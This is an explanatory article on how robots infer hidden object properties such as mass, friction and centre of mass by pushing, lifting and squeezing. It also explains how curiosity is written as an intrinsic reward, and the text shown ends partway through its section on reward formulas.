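# Curiosity-driven robots that learn object properties by touch, and why they are tested in simulation first

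## What can a robot learn about an object only by touching it?

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as picking them up, pushing them, pouring from them or opening them. Most robots that do this use a camera to find an object's position, shape and colour. How the object responds to force depends on physical properties such as its mass, its stiffness and its friction against the table, which a robot can often measure only by touching it. Some robots measure these properties to prepare for a task. Others do so out of curiosity, which in this field means that their training rewards them for novelty, surprise or learning itself.

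Two closed one-litre milk cartons of the same brand, one full and one empty, reflect the same light, so even a sharper camera would not help a robot distinguish them. The full carton weighs a little over a kilogram and the empty one perhaps 30 grams. A robot that grips and lifts the empty carton as if it were full will dent it and jerk it upwards, while a grip gentle enough for the empty carton will let the full one slide out of the robot's fingers.

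A camera image does allow a guess at an object's physical properties. *PhysVGGT* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates mass, friction and stiffness from a single image. Its mass estimator was trained on synthetic pictures. On real photographs of household objects, it scored within 0.022 of the median human guess, which scored 0.675 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That is accurate enough to distinguish the mass of a brick from that of a box of cereal. But the network, like a person, relies on how much similar-looking objects usually weigh, so it has to estimate the same mass for both cartons.

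*PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much lifting an object improves a robot's estimate of its mass, using a robot arm and five objects of between 13 and 963 grams. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and replies in text, was wrong by 152 grams on average when it estimated mass from a photograph alone. Calculating mass from the extra load on the arm's joints during a 15-centimetre lift reduced the average error to 38 grams. In the paper's soda-can test, the empty can and the lightest full one could differ by 193 grams, a gap that only the lift is accurate enough to detect reliably. Giving the model the raw joint readings as well did not significantly improve its estimates; the gain came from putting the readings through a physics formula. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) also found current vision-language models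 unreliable at estimating mass, though extra visual cues in the prompt improved their estimates significantly.

### The hidden properties

Six properties account for most of the trouble.

- *Mass* sets the force needed to lift an object or get it moving. Misjudging it produces the dented carton or the dropped one.
- *Centre of mass* is the point about which an object balances. *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a hammer: a robot that takes it by the handle may fail to raise the head. The further the grip lies from the centre of mass, the greater the turning force, until, as *XDen-1K* (2025) describes, it overcomes the friction of the fingers and the object rotates out of the grasp. The experiments in *ArtReg* (2025) used objects with a weight hidden inside. They looked the same as unweighted ones, but turned when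 the robot pushed them through their geometric centre.
- *Friction* is the resistance of two surfaces to sliding over each other. With too little of it an object slips from the hand, or slides away when the robot means to tip it.
- *Stiffness* is the force it takes to compress an object by a given distance. Lin and colleagues set out two dark avocados that both looked ripe, only one of which was soft. A robot that gets this wrong picks the hard one or bruises the other.
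- *Restitution* is the share of its speed that an object keeps when it bounces. A robot that throws a basketball at a backboard without knowing it will miss.
- *Joints* determine how the parts of an object move against each other: on a hinge, along a slide, or not at all. A robot that swings a sliding door as if it had hinges strains both the door and its own arm.

A robot can recover from many of these errors, for example by tightening its grip when it feels a carton slipping. *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on tasks where it cannot, such as striking a puck towards a goal beyond the arm's reach or tossing an object whose weight is off-centre. In these tasks, the robot cannot correct for a wrong assumption about the object's properties after striking or releasing it.

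### Acting in order to sense

Roboticists use the term *interactive perception* for acting on an object to sense something that looking alone does not reveal. Bohg, Hausman and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Perception*, explain why this works using the example of a robot that has to estimate the weight of a sphere on a table. Looking at the sphere from more angles would not help. If a person pushes the sphere, the robot sees it roll, but a light sphere pushed softly and a heavy one pushed hard can stop in the same place. If the robot pushes the sphere itself, it knows the force and can estimate the weight from how far the sphere rolls. Contact creates a signal that would not otherwise exist, and the robot can interpret that signal because it knows its own action.

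People also benefit from handling objects, even when they only need to judge shape. Bohg and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which subjects had to find a reference object among irregular solids. Their accuracy was 49 per cent from a single image, 72 per cent when the objects rotated in front of them and 99 per cent when they could turn the objects in their hands.

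Touch can also improve a robot's estimates of an object's properties from camera images. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) points out that a robot can train its vision using its touch measurements as the correct answers, so no human has to label the images.

Much of the early work on these robots belongs to developmental robotics, which models robot learning on how infants learn skills through play and from the people around them. Infants grasp, shake, drop and scratch almost everything they meet. Sinapov (2013), in *Behavior-grounded multi-sensory object perception and exploration by a humanoid robot*, based a robot's exploration on this habit. The two-armed robot lifted, shook, dropped, crushed and pushed each of 50 household objects, repeating each action ten times, for a total of 2,500 interactions. It had to identify the objects without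 vision, from the sounds it recorded and the torque in its arm joints. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

| Action | Both senses | Joint torque only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crush | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Drop | 81% | 46% | 76% |
| Lift | 66% | 65% | 17% |
| Push | 65% | 15% | 64% |
| Shake | 29% | 15% | 27% |

This pattern makes physical sense because lifting loads the joints according to an object's weight but makes little noise, while the sound of a dropped object depends on its material and size. Crushing helps identify objects from torque because the arm meets resistance sooner with a tall object and harder with a stiff one. After all five actions, the robot identified 98.2 per cent of the objects, and two different actions helped more than the same action twice. However, Sinapov's robot had handled all of these objects in training, and it matched them to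 past experience without estimating their weight or stiffness. It also followed a fixed list of actions rather than choosing what to try next.

Ivaldi, Nguyen and colleagues left that choice to a child-sized humanoid robot called iCub in *Object learning through active exploration* (2013). They first had it push 14 objects 30 times each under a depth camera. Balls typically travelled more than 30 centimetres, cylinders and wheeled toys between 15 and 30, and everything else less, so distance alone roughly separated objects that roll from those that do not. The pushes also turned some objects over. The camera saw a new side of a red bear less than 5 per cent of the time, but it saw a new side of a block of coloured cubes more than 60 per cent of the time.

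In the main experiment the iCub had to learn to recognise five of these toys. At each step it selected a toy and then either pushed it, lifted and dropped it, or asked a human teacher to handle it or show it. An algorithm for intrinsic motivation, the developmental roboticists' term for curiosity, steered it towards toys on which its recognition was still improving. It spent just over half its time on the cubes, which look different from every side, and finished with 57 of 64 test images correct, against 50 for a robot that chose at random. With an unhelpful teacher, who always presented the same side, it chose to lift and drop the toys 41 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent with a good teacher. Ivaldi and colleagues report a single run for each condition, so a gap of seven images is weak evidence that curiosity helped. The robot learned to recognise the toys by their appearance, and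 used its hand mainly to turn them round for the camera.

### The basic terms, with a puck on a table

Later work uses terms from machine learning. Suppose a robot arm has to send a puck into a goal beyond its reach, at the far end of a table.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses (here the positions of the puck and of its own hand) to its next movement. The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each movement, say 1 if the puck enters the goal and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the robot collects as much reward as possible. In the standard formulation, which Kroemer and colleagues set out, the quantity to maximise is

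r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward after step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The reward need not come from the goal. If the robot computes it from its own surprise or learning, it is an *intrinsic reward*, and this is how engineers write curiosity into a machine.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense after a given action. For example, it might predict where a puck will be in one second, given its current position and the strength of a push. A *simulator* also computes the puck's path, but traditionally from equations of motion and a friction value entered by a programmer. Anyone training a robot in such a simulator therefore knows the exact friction, which nobody knows for a real table. People use these terms loosely, and the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also counts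 learned simulators as world models.

If the robot pushes the puck ten times with the same force, the puck stops in ten slightly different places because of dust, vibration and noise in the camera. This scatter is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness and can't be reduced by more experience. The robot also starts with no data on the friction between the puck and the table. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and a few pushes reduce it.

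One common way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same problem, each of which estimates the friction with a margin of error. Aoyama and colleagues average the networks' margins, expressed as variances, to get the aleatoric part, and use the variance between the networks' estimates as the epistemic part. The two add up to the total uncertainty. If five networks estimate the friction coefficient at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, each with a margin of 0.01, nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic and more data should help. If all five estimate 0.20 with a margin of 0.05, the uncertainty is aleatoric and more data of the same sort will change little.

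The boundary between randomness and what the robot can learn depends on what its model takes into account. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a change of context can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. If the table has a rough patch and the model ignores the puck's position, the patch's effect looks like random scatter. Once the model includes position, the robot can learn that effect.

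*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty disappears only when the data come from a different source, contrary to the common textbook definition of it as the uncertainty that enough data will remove. For example, a thousand photographs of a puck at rest don't reduce a robot's uncertainty about the puck's friction, but a single push does.

### Three kinds of exploration

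The word exploration covers three activities that differ in purpose, and a good result in one of them may mean little for the others.

In *open-ended curiosity* the robot has no assigned task. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) simulated a gripper and a single object, and rewarded the gripper for reaching situations in which its predictions of touch were uncertain. The gripper learned to grasp and lift the object. When the reward left out touch, it rarely touched the object. Such a robot would keep hitting a puck for as long as it could not predict the result. The measures of success are how much contact the robot makes and how useful its data are for later training. Iten and colleagues report both measures, neither of which is an estimate of the object's mass.

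*Targeted measurement* estimates a numerical value for a property chosen in advance. *PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) estimates mass and friction from the speed of the robot's hand during a single push. Hyland, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping*, argue that no single action reveals everything a robot needs, because a push along the table mixes the effects of mass and friction, and ordinary tipping gives no friction value. They combine a slide with a controlled tip to recover mass, friction and the height of the centre of mass. The two groups differ on how much one push can reveal, but both judge their estimates by the error against a known value.

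In *exploration in the service of a task*, a robot needs to learn only what the task requires. The robot of Aoyama and colleagues nudges the puck for a little over a second at most, on average, and then strikes. A rough estimate is enough for any property that hardly affects the shot. The robot of Lin and colleagues was similarly selective in a test with four soda cans, two still sealed and two with straws in them. A sealed can is unlikely to be empty, so the robot weighed only the two with straws, while a version without this selection weighed all four. The iCub experiment falls between categories because its algorithm came from research on curiosity, but the robot had a fixed job, recognising five toys, and used its score on that job to choose what to pick up next.

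## How does a push, lift or squeeze reveal a physical property?

A robot cannot measure an object's mass or friction directly, so it infers them from the positions, speeds, forces and joint torques it records. Depending on the motion, these measurements may fit only one answer or many.

Take the puck again. The robot slides it along the table, lets go of it at 1.0 m/s and sees it stop 0.5 m further on. After the release only friction slows the puck, with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). A heavier puck meets more friction but also takes more force to slow down. The two effects cancel, so the mass drops out and the stopping distance d depends only on the release speed v and the friction:

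μ = v²/(2gd) = 1.0²/(2 × 9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

The robot now has the friction and still knows nothing about the mass. To find that, it pushes the puck at a steady speed and measures the force. At steady speed the push exactly balances friction, so F = μmg, and a reading of 0.6 N gives

m = F/(μg) = 0.6/(0.102 × 9.81) ≈ 0.6 kg

Errors carry over from one step to the next. If the robot overestimates the release speed by 5 per cent, its friction estimate will be about 10 per cent too high, because the calculation squares the speed. Its mass estimate will then be about 9 per cent too low.

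Lifting gives the mass more directly. A 0.6 kg puck adds about 5.9 N to the load on the arm, whatever the table is made of. Squeezing gives stiffness. If the gripper presses with 2 N and its fingers close by 4 mm, the stiffness is 2/0.004 = 500 N/m. This is the stiffness of the object as gripped. A thicker block of the same foam would compress more under the same force, so finding the stiffness of the material itself requires accounting for the object's size and shape.

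| Action | What the robot measures | What it can work out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and let slide | Speed, stopping distance | Friction | Mass |
| Push at steady speed | Force | Friction times mass | Either one separately |
| Push that speeds up, then holds steady | Force, acceleration | Mass and friction | Height of the centre of mass |
| Lift | Extra load on the arm | Mass | Friction with the table |
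| Tip about an edge | Force, angle | Mass, height of the centre of mass | Friction with the table |
| Squeeze | Force, compression | Stiffness | Mass |

### Motions that leave the answer open

Engineers call a property *identifiable* if only one value fits the measurements. Suppose the robot had made only the steady push. A force of 0.6 N fits a mass of 0.6 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.10, 0.3 kg with 0.20, or 1.2 kg with 0.05. More pushes of the same kind would not help, because each one measures the same product of mass and friction coefficient.

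Song and Boularias (2020), in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, show when it matters that pushing does not separate mass from friction. Their robot pushed six objects, including a book, a hammer and a wrench, five times each. They divided each object into a grid of small blocks and searched for a mass and a friction value for every block that would reproduce the motion. Quite different maps of these values fitted about equally well, because the product of mass and friction was the same in each. Any of these maps could predict where the next push would send the object on the table top. But the robot had to slide the object over the table's edge until enough of it stuck out to grasp, and whether the object would stay on the table depended on where its mass lay. A robot that relied on a single map sometimes chose a position from which the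 object fell. They therefore kept all the maps, weighted each by how well it fitted, and accepted only positions that were very likely to be stable. In simulation this worked from all 100 starting positions, with 6.3 pushes on average, compared with 5.5 for a planner that had the true masses.

A robot can also resolve the ambiguity by changing the speed of its push. Accelerating an object takes an extra force equal to mass times acceleration, so F = ma + μmg. If the puck needs 0.6 N to keep moving and 1.2 N to accelerate at 1.0 m/s², the extra 0.6 N gives a mass of 0.6 kg, and the robot can then calculate the friction coefficient. This largely explains why Fujii and colleagues get both properties from one push while Hyland and colleagues say that no single action is enough. Hyland's robot pushes at 5 millimetres per second, so there is almost no acceleration to measure. Fujii's robot runs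 into the object and accelerates it, so the first 0.3 seconds after contact carry information about mass and the next 0.3 seconds about friction.

A known weight can also reveal an object's mass. In *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics* (2020), a simulated block runs into a second block of known mass and the same material, and the two slide on together. If our puck picks up a 0.3 kg puck in this way and the steady force rises from 0.6 to 0.9 N, the extra 0.3 N moves the added 0.3 kg, so the original 0.6 N must have been moving 0.6 kg.

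Hyland and colleagues tip the object instead. A finger presses down on the top and pulls, so the object pivots about its near edge. Friction with the table acts at that edge, so it has no turning effect. The balance of turning forces therefore depends on the object's mass and the height of its centre of mass, and the robot can separate the two by tracking the force as the object tilts. It first presses with 5 N and increases the force by a quarter after each attempt in which something slips. The robot then calculates friction from the mass and the force of a slow push. On four objects weighing between 0.24 and 5 kg, the friction estimates were within 5 per cent, and the largest error in any property was 15.1 per cent, for the centre of mass of a light heart-shaped block. Ten measurements of a computer monitor's mass scattered by only 8 grams, but their average was 234 grams too high, an error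 that more repetitions would not remove.

All these calculations need a known force, as does the estimate of the rolling sphere's weight in Bohg and colleagues. *PhysVLMM* (Ghosh, 2026) proves that watching a door or drawer move is not enough to determine its inertia, friction or damping. This problem doesn't arise for the sliding puck, because the robot knows that the pushing force is zero after release.

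Ghosh also proves that measuring a pull in only one direction leaves some of an object's properties undetermined. Suppose a self-closing drawer takes a steady 12 N to open. Friction and the closing spring both resist, so 12 N is the sum of their forces. If pushing the drawer shut takes 4 N, with the spring helping, then friction minus the spring force is 4 N. Friction is therefore 8 N and the spring force is 4 N.

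A robot that only has to open the drawer can stop at 12 N. *Estimating Mass Distribution of Articulated Objects using Non-prehensile Manipulation* (2019) uses a similar shortcut. When a jointed object lies flat, the friction on each segment is proportional to that segment's mass, so a robot can learn the ratios between the masses by pushing, however slippery the surface is. It needs the total mass only to calculate each segment's mass in kilograms.

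### Updating a belief

Bayesian estimation is a way of keeping track of every answer that still fits. The robot starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible value before the test. After the test, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observed result would be if that value were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown properties. The outcome is the *posterior*, and it becomes the prior for the next test.

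Suppose the robot considers just three pucks, all equally likely, and its measurements of stopping distance are typically off by 10 cm.

| Candidate | After a steady push of 0.6 N | Predicted stopping distance | After the puck stops at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 kg, friction 0.20 | 33% | 0.25 m | 5% |
| 0.6 kg, friction 0.10 | 33% | 0.51 m | 95% |
| 1.2 kg, friction 0.05 | 33% | 1.02 m | almost 0% |

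All three candidates predict 0.6 N for the steady push, so the robot needs the slide to tell them apart. Averaging the candidates before the slide would have been a mistake, because the mean mass of 0.7 kg and mean friction of 0.117 together predict a force of 0.8 N, not the 0.6 N the robot had already measured. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulators and real robots, warns of the same ambiguity when researchers fit a simulator to real pushes. The posterior then has several peaks, and calculating it exactly would mean covering every path the simulated object could take, so researchers approximate it, for instance by random sampling.

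The prior can come from a camera. In *Visuo-Tactile based Predictive Cross Modal Perception for Object Exploration in Robotics* (2024), a robot guesses an object's mass from its visible shape, refines the guess by pushing the object, and uses the result to improve its guesses about later objects. Ghosh takes the prior for an untouched drawer from similar drawers nearby that someone has already pulled. On recordings of people opening furniture in real homes, this reduced the typical error in the predicted force from 56 to 42 per cent. Pooling all the measured doors and drawers in a home did just as well, so selecting similar ones may contribute little.

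### Fitting a simulation to the real motion

A robot can also estimate an object's mass by comparing its real motion with a simulated one. The robot moves the object and records what happens, then a simulator repeats the movement with a guessed mass. A program adjusts the guess until the two motions match, raising it if a slightly larger mass would bring them closer together and lowering it if not. A *differentiable simulation* also calculates how the mismatch changes with the mass, by applying the chain rule through every time step. This gives the direction and approximate size of each adjustment.

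*Learning Object Properties Using Robot Proprioception via Differentiable Robot-Object Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a low-cost robot arm at MIT was used to find an object's mass without a camera or force sensor. The only sensors used were the joint encoders, which record the angle of each joint. The arm gripped the object, and one motor received a constant current for 0.6 seconds. A heavier object makes the arm swing more slowly. A laptop calculated the mass from one swing in under three seconds.

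| Object | True mass | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball | 50 g | 56 g |
| Light ball | 20 g | 22 g |
| Heavy cube | 23 g | 20 g |
| Light cube | 10 g | 8 g |

The errors were only 2 to 6 grams, but that is 10 to 20 per cent of the objects' masses. The arm also shook a closed container with a sphere inside. The estimated mass was 18 grams, 50 per cent above the true mass of 12 grams, and tracking the sphere as well only lowered the estimate to 16 grams. The gripper then squeezed the two cubes. According to the fit, the heavy cube was about seven times as stiff as the light one by one of two standard measures, and the simulated squeezes closely matched the real ones.

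The search can fail if the starting guess is too far from the true value. For the heavy ball, starting guesses between 0 and 191 grams all led to estimates between 55 and 58 grams. A starting guess of 4.8 kg ended at 4.9 kg, because the simulated arm moved so unrealistically that small adjustments no longer improved the match. Chen and colleagues guard against this by starting from five widely spaced guesses. *RigPI* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks a vision-language model for a sensible starting guess and a search range, then refines the guess with force and motion data.

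A good starting point does not make a property identifiable. If several combinations fit, the search returns one without indicating that others exist. Song and Boularias made use of this to obtain their collection of maps, running the search many times under different limits on mass and friction.

Fitting a full simulation can also be slow. Ghosh developed a Bayesian method that estimates the properties of a door or drawer without a simulator, and compared it with RigPI. On real pulls, the Bayesian method took 13 milliseconds per case, compared with 230 seconds for RigPI, and its error in predicting where the part would stop was 41 per cent lower. But simpler versions of the Bayesian method predicted the stopping point at least as well, so the comparison is stronger evidence that simulation is slow than that the full Bayesian calculation improves predictions.

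The simulation must also resemble the real set-up. In MIT EECS's *System lets robots identify an object's properties through handling*, Chen stresses the need for an accurate digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings. The MIT method requires a model of the object and its starting position, and the lifting tests assumed a tight grip. If the object shifted in the gripper, the program could account for the change in motion only by altering its estimate of the mass.

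### Learning to estimate from a history of motion

A neural network can learn the link between motion and physical properties from examples. It then needs no simulator to estimate a new object's properties, although the training examples usually come from one, as they do for the puck-striking robot of Aoyama and colleagues. Fujii and colleagues trained their network on 12,550 simulated pushes of a cube. Their robot has no force sensor, but every push uses the same speed command, so how its hand slows down on contact and recovers depends on the object. During training, they also penalised estimates that conflicted with Newton's second law or the law of friction.

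The network was most reliable on objects like those it was trained on. On a normalised scale, its error in mass was 0.024 for simulated objects within the training range and 0.146 for heavier or rougher ones. Another estimator, which had exact force readings, did better inside the range, at 0.004, and slightly worse outside it, at 0.161. Fujii and colleagues also tested the network on 47 combinations of real objects and surfaces without retraining it. With the familiar cube, its mass estimates tended to be too low and its friction estimates too high. These errors partly cancel when mass and friction are multiplied, which suggests that the network estimated their combined effect better than it separated the two.

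In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined a learned estimator with a guess from photographs. Their robot used a rod to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. A 143-gram weight near the top or bottom of the T shifted the centre of mass, which changed how the block turned when pushed.

The pushing policy learned in simulation, with the true centre of mass as one of its inputs. Ten networks then learned to estimate the centre of mass from the last ten steps of motion, and together they also gave its uncertainty. For the real block, the vision-language model GPT-5 supplied an estimate and a margin of its own from photographs. The robot combined the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller margin:

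θ = (θ₁/σ₁² + θ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ their margins. With the weight at the top, GPT-5 put the centre of mass 4.0 cm above the middle, give or take 1.4 cm. Suppose that after some pushing the networks arrive at 6.5 cm, give or take 0.7. Half the margin means four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 6.0 cm. The true value was 6.1.

Wang and colleagues compared this with policies that had only one source of information, and with domain randomization. Domain randomization trains a single policy on many centres of mass so that it works for all of them without estimating any. A trial succeeded if the block ended within 3 cm and 20 degrees of the target.

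| Source of the centre of mass | Weight at the bottom (24 trials) | Weight at the top (21 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 96% | 90% |
| Photographs and interaction (Phys2Real) | 100% | 57% |
| Photographs only | 92% | 5% |
| Interaction only | 79% | 14% |
| No estimate (domain randomization) | 79% | 24% |

With the weight at the bottom, the photographs alone were nearly enough. With the weight at the top, GPT-5's guess was 2 cm too low, and a policy that used it uncorrected succeeded once in 21 trials. Domain randomization, which used no estimate, succeeded five times, so acting on a wrong estimate can be worse than having none. Interaction alone produced three successes. Wang and colleagues think this is because the networks start from a value near the middle of their training range, so the first few pushes are badly placed and leave the block in positions that were rare in the policy's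 training. Starting with an estimate from the photographs improves those first pushes, which then correct the estimate. A better estimate could still raise the success rate from 57 per cent to as much as 90 per cent.

Another test gave the robot deliberately wrong guesses. With a guess 8 cm from the truth, Phys2Real succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 4 for a policy that could not correct the guess. But the stated margin grew with the error, from 1 to 8 cm, so the formula gave the worst guesses very little weight. A wrong guess with a small stated margin would be a harder test, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

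The evidence is also narrow, covering only two objects and one axis, with motion-capture cameras tracking the object. On the second object, a hammer, Phys2Real and domain randomization both succeeded every time. Phys2Real was faster, at 78 seconds against 91, but the times varied by more than 40 seconds between trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Properties without names or units

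In one Phys2Real trial, the networks' uncertainty rose again after the robot stopped touching the block, although the centre of mass had not moved. The networks take only the last ten steps as input, so they soon lose information from earlier contact. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) keeps that information in a single number that persists from one moment to the next. The number has no unit, and nobody decides in advance what it should represent.

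The robots learned from people who steered them through tasks with objects that looked identical but had weights in different places. If a pouch tilted when lifted, for instance, the person put it down and gripped it elsewhere. The researchers recorded which object was used but didn't measure any of them. A network learned to predict what the camera would show over the next second or two, given the robot's planned movements and one adjustable number per object. Training adjusted the numbers along with the network, so each came to represent whatever made that object respond differently. A policy then learned to imitate the people, with the object's number as an extra input.

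When the robot encounters a new object, the number starts at the value for an evenly weighted object. The robot acts, compares the prediction with what its camera records, and shifts the number in the direction that would have reduced the error, leaving both networks unchanged. This closely resembles differentiable simulation, but with a learned model in place of the equations of motion.

In a task of placing a pouch inside a frame, this raised the success rate from 41 to 67 per cent, or from 11 to 18 of 27 attempts. In a box-pushing task it made almost no difference at first, with a success rate of 50 per cent against 48 for ordinary imitation. After the researchers retrained the prediction network on the robot's own attempts, including the failures, success rose to 65 per cent with the same policy. Better predictions made the number steadier, and the robot stopped shifting its contact point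 unnecessarily.

The retrained box-pusher succeeded almost as often with unfamiliar weight positions (64 per cent) as with familiar ones (67 per cent). But in a simulated task of lifting a bar and holding it level, success fell from over 90 per cent with familiar positions to around 30 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Ordinary imitation had a 22 per cent success rate on the unfamiliar bars, which dropped to 7 per cent with a longer memory of recent observations. The larger drop on the bar task may be partly because its demonstrations covered only three weight positions, while the box demonstrations covered five.

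The number could also mislead the robot, because it sometimes changed too slowly after the pouch tilted. The robot then tried to push a visibly tilted pouch into the frame, which the ordinary imitator never did. The policy had learned to rely on the number and could follow it even when the camera showed the tilt.

An explicit estimate, such as a mass in kilograms, is easier to check because anyone can put the object on a scale. It can also be used for tasks the robot has never practised. Song and Boularias, for example, use mass maps learned from pushing to calculate whether an object will balance. Explicit estimates can also be combined with other estimates of the same quantity. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned code in an earlier method with a centre of mass in centimetres so that they could merge it with GPT-5's estimate. But explicit estimates depend on a physical model being right.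 Fujii and colleagues assume that the mass is evenly distributed, and Hyland and colleagues assume that the object hardly bends.

An implicit estimate like Kajitsuka's needs no such model, which helps with a floppy pouch that no simple formula describes. It depends instead on the demonstrations covering the relevant differences and on one number being able to represent them. No instrument can measure that number, but researchers can test whether it improves predictions. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this by giving their prediction network another object's number. On average, predictions got worse for the pouch and the bar, as expected, but for some of the boxes another object's number worked better than the correct one.

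Either kind of estimate can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. Song and Boularias's maps all gave accurate predictions of how a hammer would slide across the table, but conflicting predictions of whether it would fall off the edge. Similarly, a number learned from pushing could give a wrong prediction when the robot first lifts the object. If the estimate is a mass in kilograms, the robot can at least compare it with the load on its arm.

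## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

When a robot slides a puck or tips a monitor to measure a property of the object, an engineer has chosen both the property and the action. For a curious robot, the engineer supplies only a formula for its intrinsic reward. Depending on the formula, the robot may lift an unfamiliar box or spend hours flicking a cloth.

### Machines that get bored

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a curiosity-driven system in 1991, in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. It had two neural networks, one of which learned to predict what the system would sense after each action. The other chose the actions and received a reward when the prediction was wrong, so it learned to seek out situations that the first network could not yet predict. As the predictions improved, the reward shrank and the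 system moved on to other situations, which is the "boredom" in the title.

However, some things, such as radio static, never become predictable, so a system rewarded for its prediction errors could listen to static forever. In a second paper the same year, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built robots on this principle in the 2000s and called the quantity *learning progress*. In their best-known experiment, with Verena Hafner, they put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or bat. Its software sorted its experiences into groups, tracked how fast its predictions were improving in each, and mostly chose actions from the group where they were improving fastest. The dog moved aimlessly at first, and later came to bite the toy it could bite and bat the toy it could bat. The algorithm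 that steered the iCub towards toys it was still learning to recognise comes from the same line of work.

### Babies and impossible toys

Developmental psychologists have found that surprise also directs what infants do with their hands. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that rolled down a ramp toward a wall and disappeared behind a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, while others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. A separate group watched a toy slide along a surface and either stay on it or move past the edge without falling.

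Each infant then had a minute with that toy and a new one. Infants who had seen an ordinary event divided their time about equally, while those who had seen an impossible one preferred the toy from that event. They also tended to test the property the toy had seemed to violate. They banged a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall more than they dropped it, and did the reverse with a toy that had seemed to hover. The evidence for this last pattern is weak, with ten infants in each group. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 3 times in 100 for banging and about 6 times in 100 for dropping.

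Surprise also helped the infants learn. When the experimenter made the toy squeak, the infants linked the sound to the toy only if it had just done something impossible. They did not learn the sound of a new toy that appeared after the impossible event, so the effect was specific to the surprising object, not due to greater alertness.

Stahl told Smithsonian Magazine that the babies were testing hypotheses, as scientists do. But Perez and Feigenson (2022) point out in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* that the babies may only have been re-enacting what they had seen. The researchers repeated the trick with the wall, then turned the wall round to show some infants a large hole in it. Those infants no longer preferred the surprising toy, and the longer they had looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy. An infant who just wanted to replay the event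 would have had as much reason to do so after seeing the hole.

This result also bears on the choice of formula, because a reward for expected learning can explain it but a reward for past error cannot. Both groups of infants had seen the same impossible event, so their predictions had presumably failed by the same amount, but one group had more left to find out.

### Six formulas

Suppose a robot arm can reach three objects: a wooden puck it has pushed a thousand times, a closed box with a loose weight inside that it has never touched, and a thin cloth that flutters when flicked and lands somewhere different each time. A useful form of curiosity would send the robot to the box.

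The simplest reward is the size of the *prediction error*:

r = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is what the robot senses after acting, φ condenses it into a list of numbers called features, and φ̂ is the world model's prediction of those features. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the features come from a network that identifies the robot's action by comparing the situations before and after it. Clouds passing outside the window don't help identify the action, so the features tend to leave them out. The robot goes to the box, where its predictions are poor. Unfortunately, it also goes to the cloth, which the features include because the robot's own flick sets it moving.

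Random Network Distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards *novelty* and makes no prediction about the future:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The network f has random weights that never change, and a second network, f̂, learns to copy its output. The copy is accurate for situations the robot has often sensed and inaccurate for others, so the copying error measures how unfamiliar a situation is. This novelty reward differs from a reward for prediction error. Nobody can predict the result of a coin toss, so the prediction error stays high, but both sides of the coin soon become familiar and the novelty reward disappears.

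What counts as novel depends on the robot's sensors. The robot earns a reward for an unfamiliar weight only if its input includes a measurement that weight affects, such as joint torque.

*Ensemble disagreement* requires several world models, which start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. The reward is the spread of their predictions:

r = σ²(s,a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖μₖ(s,a) − μ̄(s,a)‖²

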